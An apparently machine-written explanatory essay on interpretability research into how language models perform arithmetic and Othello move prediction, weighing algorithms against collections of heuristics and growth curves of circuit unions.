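| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

The probability of the answer with only the intended digit changed generally rose far more than the probability of any other mixture of the two answers. The digits are therefore at least partly separate, though the swap often failed in the largest model.

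These groups are much larger than the sets of heuristic neurons. In Llama 3 8B, they include about 60% of the neurons in an average layer, more than 40 times the 200 that Nikankin and colleagues kept. The Fisher score measures whether a neuron responds to digits, not whether it affects the answer, so many of these neurons may be unnecessary.

The digit groups also leave out carrying, which any digit-by-digit method needs. Baeumel and colleagues excluded carries from their main experiments, then tested them separately. They moved the units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. The last digit of the answer tended to change from 8 to 2, but the carry usually didn't transfer, so the answer became 572 rather than 582. The model must handle carries outside these groups.

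To connect their groups with the heuristics, the researchers inspected the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each position in each of ten layers. A neuron that responds to even answers belonged to the units group, and one that responds to answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. It makes sense to call these neurons fragments of digit circuits, but the description fits other heuristics less well. The neuron for answers from 150 to 180 depends on two digits, and Nikankin and colleagues' list of rules also includes remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, which depend on every digit.

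### Adding 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model can also add numbers without a separate carrying step. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku on "calc: 36+59=" and found several parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. Another works on the last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for answers ending in 5. A third has intermediate precision.

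An estimate and a last digit are enough to determine the answer. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to 88–97, the answer must be 95. The estimate already includes the carry from 6 + 9. But when asked how it got 95, Haiku describes the school method of carrying the 1.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the pathways by reversing the activations of particular features. Reversing those for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, so they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

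The feature that combines 6 and 9 acts like an entry in a lookup table. The model needs such intermediate features because of how a single feature works. A feature fires when its total input is positive, and for a sum x + y that input has the form f(x) + g(y). Suppose one feature detected all sums equal to 5 directly from the two numbers. It would have to fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

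If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. So the feature would also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs of numbers and then grouping the pairs that give the same result.

Arora and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own neurons on 10,000 sums and found some whose contributions depend on the last digit of the answer and others that depend on the tens digit. The lookup features therefore aren't just an effect of training a second network to extract them.

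Haiku also uses its lookup features outside explicit sums. The feature for 6 and 9 is active when the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changes the prediction to 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45.

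Ameisen and colleagues describe the process as several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent program with a single confident output. This fits the individual features, few of which represent the full answer until the last layers. But the features feed into one another in a definite order, and together they form a method that someone could write down.

### Numbers as angles

Other researchers describe the method in terms of waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models represent a number a partly as positions on circles:

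angle = a/T of a full turn

where T is the number of steps that complete a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On a circle with T = 10, the number 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which ends at the same place as half a turn, so the sum ends in 5. On a circle with T = 100, the same sum ends at 0.95 of a turn, which stands for 95. They found evidence for this "Clock" algorithm in three mid-sized models.

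A circle with T = 100 would be enough for two-digit answers if the model could read it perfectly. But 95 and 96 are only a hundredth of a turn apart on that circle, compared with a tenth of a turn on the circle with T = 10. A model can therefore combine a rough reading of the first circle with an easier reading of the second. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split. In the models it studied, MLP blocks mainly used slow waves to estimate the answer's size, while attention heads used fast waves for properties such as whether the answer is even.

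Waves and heuristics can both describe the same neuron. A neuron that fires for numbers with remainder 2 after division by 5 repeats its activity every five numbers, so it also follows a wave with T = 5. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that waves can't describe Haiku's features for answers that begin with particular digits, such as 95.

The strongest evidence for a shared procedure comes from questions about months, weekdays and hours. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding modulo 12 directly. When they moved the relevant activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

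The conversion to a month can fail even when the sum is right. On month questions the model answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the same test still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. So a wrong answer is not good evidence that the model lacks a procedure for adding.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition step to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. These neurons form clusters for different values of T. Shilov and colleagues list 28 of these neurons for plain sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. If the shorter lists all come from the same 28, adding the other three tasks doesn't enlarge the union. The 28 aren't a complete circuit. Feucht and colleagues selected them from a single layer because their outputs lined up with the directions that carry the sum, and the model needs other components to read the question and convert the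 result.

### Symbols, code and word problems

Reuse is less complete when researchers count more neurons. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3-8B the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. They ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards separately for each format and compared the top neurons from the three rankings. They measured overlap with the three-way Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in all three lists divided by the number in at least one. The index peaked when each list had 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the lists grew longer.

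This suggests that the three formats share a core of strong neurons and differ more in the weaker ones. Noise in the weaker scores could produce the same pattern, so a researcher would also need to compare lists from separate samples in the same format.

In Llama-3-8B, the three formats share between 733 and 803 neurons, depending on the operator. If these come from the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, as the described method implies, each format has 3,200 neurons, and about a quarter of them are common to all three. For addition, where the formats share 784 neurons, the union would then contain between about 4,400 and 8,000, or 40% to 150% more than a single format.

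Naganna and colleagues also tested the shared core by ablation. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's when they kept only the shared neurons among the top 100 to 500 in each layer and left attention heads and earlier layers intact. Removing only the shared neurons did far more damage than removing random ones. A large union can therefore contain a smaller set that is enough for every format, as in the copying task with rare and common words.

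The same model can still do a calculation in one format and fail in another. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of the multiplication problems written as code but only 75% of those written as symbols. The researchers took problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. Copying the neurons shared among the top 50 or so in each layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

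Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit across formats, but in different states. Their result clearly shows that the model can use the same neurons to express an answer for each format. As with the late-layer swaps in the copying task, it is weaker evidence that the model computes the answer in the same way across formats.

The neurons' roles also stay fairly stable. When the researchers assigned rules to the shared neurons separately in each format, the rule types had an average Jaccard index of 0.75 between pairs of formats. Only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same types in all three formats, but for each operator this was several times more than random relabelling would give.

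Shilov and colleagues found reusable groups of neurons without choosing arithmetic in advance. They scored Llama-3.1-8B's neurons on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and grouped those that were often important together. One group has eight neurons in two layers and handles addition in various contexts. It also helps the model complete a sentence about 43 cases, 40 of them at the border, where the correct number for the rest is "three". Without the group, the model predicts "four".

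Another group, of 42 neurons in four layers, is used for written multiplication, the prime factors of 799, and a conversion from kilometres to miles. Each group can replace the other neurons only in its own layers, while all other layers run normally, so eight neurons can't add two numbers by themselves. Most of the model remains unexplained. The discovered groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

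### A finite set of rules

A bag of heuristics can be finite. There are only 55 pairs of last digits if order doesn't matter. Suppose a model had one lookup feature for each pair. A researcher who traced random two-digit sums would find about 45 of these features after 100 sums and nearly all of them after 500. The union would then stop growing, as it does for the 2,000 rules in case B. The 55 features would also give the last digit of the sum of two numbers of any length.

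Children who learn column addition memorise the same 55 sums and combine them with a rule for carrying. Haiku combines its lookup features with an estimate of the answer's size. A general method can be built from narrow rules, so finding such rules inside a model is not evidence that it lacks a general method.

The published evidence doesn't settle how widely the models' methods apply. Most of these experiments use numbers small enough for the model to write the answer as one token, and estimating an answer to within ten gets harder as numbers grow. Models that write one digit at a time face a different task. Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B just before it wrote the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer. They found many neurons for the hundreds, fewer for the tens and none for the units, which the model would not need until two tokens later. A researcher who traced only the first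 digit of each answer would therefore miss the neurons for the last digit, however many sums they included.

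## Can a growth curve tell an algorithm from a collection of heuristics?

A growth curve alone can't distinguish an algorithm from a collection of heuristics. Some algorithms have unions that keep growing, and some collections of heuristics have unions that stop. The case for inferring the mechanism from the curve rests on three premises:

- An algorithm reuses a fixed set of parts on every input, so the union of its per-prompt circuits flattens early.
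- An open-ended collection of heuristics needs new parts for new inputs, so its union keeps rising.
- The components in the count correspond to those parts, and the traced prompts are a fair sample of the task.

Whether a model has learned an algorithm or a collection of heuristics matters because it affects what the model does with inputs nobody has tried. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives the example of parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. A strong model should apply the same method at every string length. A model that learned a different method for each length would eventually run out of capacity and fail on longer strings.

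A model has finitely many components, so an "open-ended" collection can only be one that is large compared with the number of prompts anyone will trace.

### Algorithms with a growing union

If an algorithm looks up answers in a large table, its union grows as the prompts cover more of the table. Suppose a model translates English nouns into French with 100 components that handle the request and another two for each noun it stores. Its union has 2,100 components after 1,000 different nouns and 40,100 after 20,000, although the procedure never changes. The union of a model that looks up US state capitals would grow in the same way, but it would stop growing once the prompts had covered all 50 states.

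This growth comes from the task. Nothing about the word "dog" implies "chien", so any system that translates it has to store the pair. But a short procedure can replace a table of sums, so a rising curve is more informative for addition than for translation.

A table differs from a collection of very narrow heuristics because all its entries have the same form and one procedure reads them. The components might well look alike in both cases, since each responds to one word and promotes one answer. But a researcher who knew the procedure and had a French dictionary could predict how the model handles a noun that nobody has traced. They couldn't make such a prediction from thousands of unrelated rules, even if those rules used as many components.

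Selection errors and interchangeable components can also make a fixed procedure's union grow, as in the earlier examples.

### Heuristics with a flat union

If a model uses a finite set of heuristics, the curve flattens once the prompts have covered every rule, because no new components are left to add. For example, a model that adds numbers using lookup features for the 55 pairs of last digits would add no more of these features once every pair had appeared. A narrow dataset also flattens the curve, whatever method the model uses. A dataset of two-digit sums, for instance, leaves out any rules that apply only to larger numbers.

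Coarse components have a similar effect, because a whole MLP block joins the union only once, even if later prompts use different neurons in it. Under EAP-IG, the head-and-block circuits that Li and Subramani found for two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56. If the two circuits are the same size, only about 28% of one is missing from the other. Larger circuits look even more consistent. When the researchers kept the top 30% of heads and blocks for each prompt, median reuse rose to 98%.

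The strength of a growth curve as evidence depends on how often each kind of mechanism produces a curve of that shape. Suppose nine in ten collections of heuristics had a rising curve, and six in ten algorithms did too. Seeing a rising curve would then multiply the odds in favour of heuristics by only 1.5.

### Modular addition

Small transformers that do modular addition are the clearest example of models that use a known algorithm. In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network with four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, then worked out how it finds the answers.

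The network adds numbers as angles, a similar method to the one that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose for language models. For the sum a + b, it gives each candidate answer c a logit that is close to a weighted sum of five waves:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Each wave peaks at 1 when c is the right answer. One wave isn't enough to identify it, because with k = 14 an answer too large by 8 scores 0.998. With equal weights, the five waves together give this wrong answer only 1.4 out of a possible 5.

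These waves explain 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing every frequency except these five made it better. Most of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons follows a simple function of a single frequency. Replacing each of those neurons with its function increased the loss (the training measure of error) by only 3%.

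The union this algorithm predicts depends on which components are counted. A single prompt should be enough to find all five frequencies. The union of neurons should take slightly more prompts to complete, because each neuron's activity rises and falls with the inputs. If each of the 433 neurons mattered on a random half of the prompts, the union would contain about 217 neurons after one prompt, 420 after five and nearly all 433 after ten.

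A network that had memorised its training data would also have a flat curve, because its union couldn't exceed 512 neurons. Early in training, Nanda and colleagues' network had memorised the answers to about 3,800 training sums but did badly on sums outside the training set. With so few neurons, many probably helped compute the answers to a large number of sums each. The neuron curve might therefore have looked much the same before and after the network learned the algorithm.

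Nanda and colleagues don't plot a union over prompts for either stage. The closest measurement is in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023). Varma and colleagues reasoned that a general method covers a new training example without changing, while a memorising network has to store nearly every example. To test this, they trained some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorise, and others on enough real sums for the trigonometric method to take over.

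For each network, they measured the overall size of the weights and the size of the logits those weights produced. The memorising networks needed larger weights to produce logits of a given size as the number of training examples grew, while the trigonometric networks did not.

This pattern matches the inference's prediction, in networks whose mechanisms are known. But the horizontal axis is the number of training examples, and each point requires a newly trained network, so nobody could measure this curve by tracing more prompts in a finished language model. Random answers, like French nouns, also have to be stored. Varma and colleagues add that their explanation assumes no circuits exist between the two types, whereas a realistic model probably has many families of circuits that vary in efficiency.

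### OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT has one of the best-documented collections of rules. It is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on random games of Othello to predict legal moves. A move is legal if it places a piece next to a straight line of the opponent's pieces that ends with one of the player's own.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a report on a 2024 project, breaks this rule into 1,036 board patterns. Each pattern combines an empty square with one particular line beside it. The report identifies 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for a single square almost perfectly. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons cover 75.2% of all patterns, or 90.6% by a looser standard. Ablating one such neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of a move to its square by 1.5% on average, compared with a change of 0.03% for other squares.

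The board has 672 such patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, which gives the total of 1,036. Of these, 76 are for the four central squares, which are occupied from the start of the game, so at most 960 can make a move legal.

Suppose a typical position contained 12 of the 960 patterns and all the patterns were equally common. The union would then have about 690 patterns after 100 positions from different games and 950 after 400. A researcher who stopped at 100 would see the union still growing quickly, even though the curve would be nearly flat by 400. Real patterns aren't equally common, so the union would take longer to level off. The report doesn't plot such a curve, and no study appears to have measured one.

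All 960 patterns are cases of one rule that fits in a single sentence. A commenter on the report also questions whether a transformer of this size could find the legal moves in a more orderly way. The network has to check every square in the same pass, so it would need many copies of even a general pattern detector. The large number of neurons may therefore result from how a transformer works rather than from the lack of a general rule.

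Other rules in the network are harder to summarise. One circuit that tracks whose pieces are where marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. This rule sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers have to correct the result. The report's best guess is that OthelloGPT uses only a bag of independent heuristics, though it doesn't rule out an additional, succinct algorithm.

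Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a decision tree to each neuron to find out how many follow short rules. Each tree predicts its neuron's activity from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

Singh and colleagues then ablated the neurons that their trees linked to a particular pattern. On squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of those where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore have some causal support, but more than half of the layer's neurons have no short description yet. Some of them may follow rules too long for the trees to capture, and others may not follow rules. *Exploring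 how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tested one set of rules for working out which pieces a move flips, and found that the network doesn't use them.

### Circuit stability and generalisation

There is some evidence that models generalise better when they use similar circuits throughout a task. Sun's measure, circuit stability, starts by dividing a task into subtasks, such as sums with different numbers of digits. For each subtask, Sun scores every edge by the average effect of ablating it. The scores put the edges in order of importance, and Sun compares these orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones:

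stability = average rank correlation between the edge scores of two randomly drawn subtasks

If there are several ways to divide the task, the lowest average counts. Sun applied the measure in three case studies.

Sun divided addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were mostly in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order of the numbers doesn't change the answer. The model solved 70% of the sums with a six-digit number followed by a two-digit one, but only 47% when the two-digit number came first.

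The next case study used phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to evaluate logical expressions. If "not" is the only operator, extra parentheses don't change an expression's value. Yet the model's circuits differed significantly between expressions with and without them, and adding parentheses reduced its performance by 40%. With "and" in the expression, parentheses can change the answer. The circuits differed again, but performance was much more stable. Sun therefore regards the change of circuit as a bad sign in the first case and as appropriate in the second. That judgement requires knowing in advance which inputs the model should process differently.

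Finally, Sun asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B whether statements about sports were plausible. Prompting them to reason step by step increased both accuracy and stability. But Sun had split these prompts into five groups at random, so the groups were not real subtasks. As Sun acknowledges, the result mostly concerns how much the circuit varies between samples.

A consistent circuit doesn't guarantee correct answers, either. When Gemma 2 2B added two numbers of the same length, the problems with two- to eight-digit numbers were all in one group, but accuracy fell from 94% for two digits to 22% for eight. Rank correlation also gives weight to edges that hardly matter. Gemma 2 2B has more than 79,000 edges, and Sun builds explicit circuits from the top 200 components. If noise reorders thousands of weak edges, stability falls even though the important edges are the same.

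A larger study supports the link with generalisation. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words. For each format, they took the top 1% of neurons as the circuit:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard index with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
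|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.005, so even the Italian overlap is far above chance. The digit circuit also helped predict which individual problems a model would solve. Answers were nearly always wrong when the problem hardly engaged the circuit. Strong engagement made a right answer more likely but did not guarantee it.

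The overlap might not cause the success. A model that misreads Italian number words may fail to activate its addition neurons because it never has the right numbers to add. de Varda and colleagues also say they can't infer from the shared neurons which algorithm the models use.

### Do different circuits mean redundant algorithms?

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found different circuits for different templates and draws a stronger conclusion from them. It argues that one circuit should be enough for a model, because people can solve every version of a task with one method. It infers that a model with several circuits must have redundant algorithms, using one for template A and another for template B. The paper treats intelligence as the ability to compress information, so it concludes that such models are less intelligent than they could be.

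The weak step is inferring different algorithms from different circuits. In the copying task, Makou and colleagues found that circuits could differ in nearly half their edges with no reliable sign that they computed anything different. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) report a similar result in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, which traced IOI circuits in Pythia models at checkpoints across 300 billion training tokens. Individual heads changed roles and the circuits varied considerably in size, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

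Modular addition is another example, for which researchers have described two kinds of circuit, called "clock" and "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both implement the same, more abstract algorithm, which combines several partial clues about the answer until only one number fits. The number of frequencies this algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n, while a complete table of sums has n² entries.

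However, none of these studies shows that template circuits are interchangeable. Makou and colleagues didn't vary the template, and Tigges and colleagues compared stages of training, which doesn't explain why one finished model would use different heads for different templates. The earlier circuit swaps gave mixed results. The senators circuit failed on the teachers sentence, but only seven of the 136 pairs of task variants failed in both directions. Models may therefore have separate algorithms for some changes of wording, but low overlap between circuits isn't enough to identify them.

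Sun accepts that different circuits can carry out the same procedure, but still considers this a weakness in the model because duplicate mechanisms make its description longer, and learning theory generally gives weaker guarantees of generalisation for longer descriptions. This objection is reasonable when the copies are needless, but less convincing for OthelloGPT, which may need separate detectors because it has to check every square at once.

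### A stronger test

A growth curve is more informative if the researcher also finds out what the components that join the union late do. A stronger test is to run several of the earlier checks on held-out templates, which are phrasings not used to build the union. The researcher counts the components in each new prompt's circuit that are missing from the union, compares that count with the one from retracing the original prompts, and ablates the new components on the prompts where they appeared. The researcher also checks how well the model answers with only the frozen union intact.

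Even if ablating the new components lowers accuracy, they could belong to a table, a collection of heuristics or an algorithm. The last part of the test is therefore whether they fit rules that the researcher has already written down. These rules have to predict when a component will be active and which answers it will promote, and the researcher should check them on prompts that weren't used to write them. This makes it possible to compare the growth of the union with the growth of the description:

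description length = length of the general rules + length of the table entries and exceptions

A list of what each neuron does can grow much faster than a general description of the network. In OthelloGPT, specifying one of the 960 patterns takes about 10 bits (yes-or-no choices). Singh and colleagues' trees can test about 320 properties of the board, so specifying an arbitrary rule with four conditions takes about 37 bits. If a new neuron detects one of the known patterns, it adds 10 bits to the list but nothing to the statement that the network has detectors for all the patterns.

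This comparison depends on describing the components in the right terms. Someone who described the neurons for modular addition with numerical ranges, without thinking of waves, would need a long, irregular list for each neuron. A short description that makes accurate predictions is good evidence of a general method, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody has found it yet. Vague rules cause the opposite error, because they can fit almost any component.

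### Example: English plurals

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model forms plurals, using prompts such as "one box, two". The researcher traces 1,000 prompts from ten templates and finds a circuit of about 100 neurons for each prompt. The union of these circuits has 1,500 neurons and is still growing as prompts are added. The simple inference is that the model uses a collection of heuristics.

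The researcher then tests five new templates. The regular nouns are ones already traced, while the irregular nouns, such as "mouse" and "goose", are new. These are the invented results:

| Measurement | Regular nouns | New irregular nouns |
|---|---|---|
| New neurons per prompt | 7 | 11 |
| New neurons when the original prompts are traced again | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy of the full model | 97% | 90% |
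| Accuracy after ablating the new neurons | 96% | 30% |
| Accuracy with only the frozen union | 95% | 25% |

For regular nouns, new templates add more neurons than repeated tracing does, but these neurons matter little to the model's behaviour. For irregular nouns, the new neurons matter a great deal. The researcher examines those with a large effect and finds that nine in ten fit a rule already on the list, namely that a neuron promotes the irregular plural of one particular noun. The description grows by one entry for each such noun, but the procedure stays the same.

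The frozen union could still contain a stored plural for every regular noun in the dataset. To check, the researcher tests it on made-up nouns, with prompts such as "one blick, two". If the union produces "blicks", the model has a general rule for regular nouns as well as a table of exceptions. English has a limited number of irregular plurals, so the union should eventually stop growing, but the researcher could identify the rule before then.

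The results would instead point to heuristics if the frozen union failed on regular nouns in new templates and each important new neuron needed a separate rule to describe it. For example, one neuron might add "-es" only to the names of containers, and another might add "-s" only in recipes. If the new neurons mattered but the researcher could find no rule that fitted them, the test would be inconclusive, because they could belong to either a collection of heuristics or an algorithm that nobody can yet describe.
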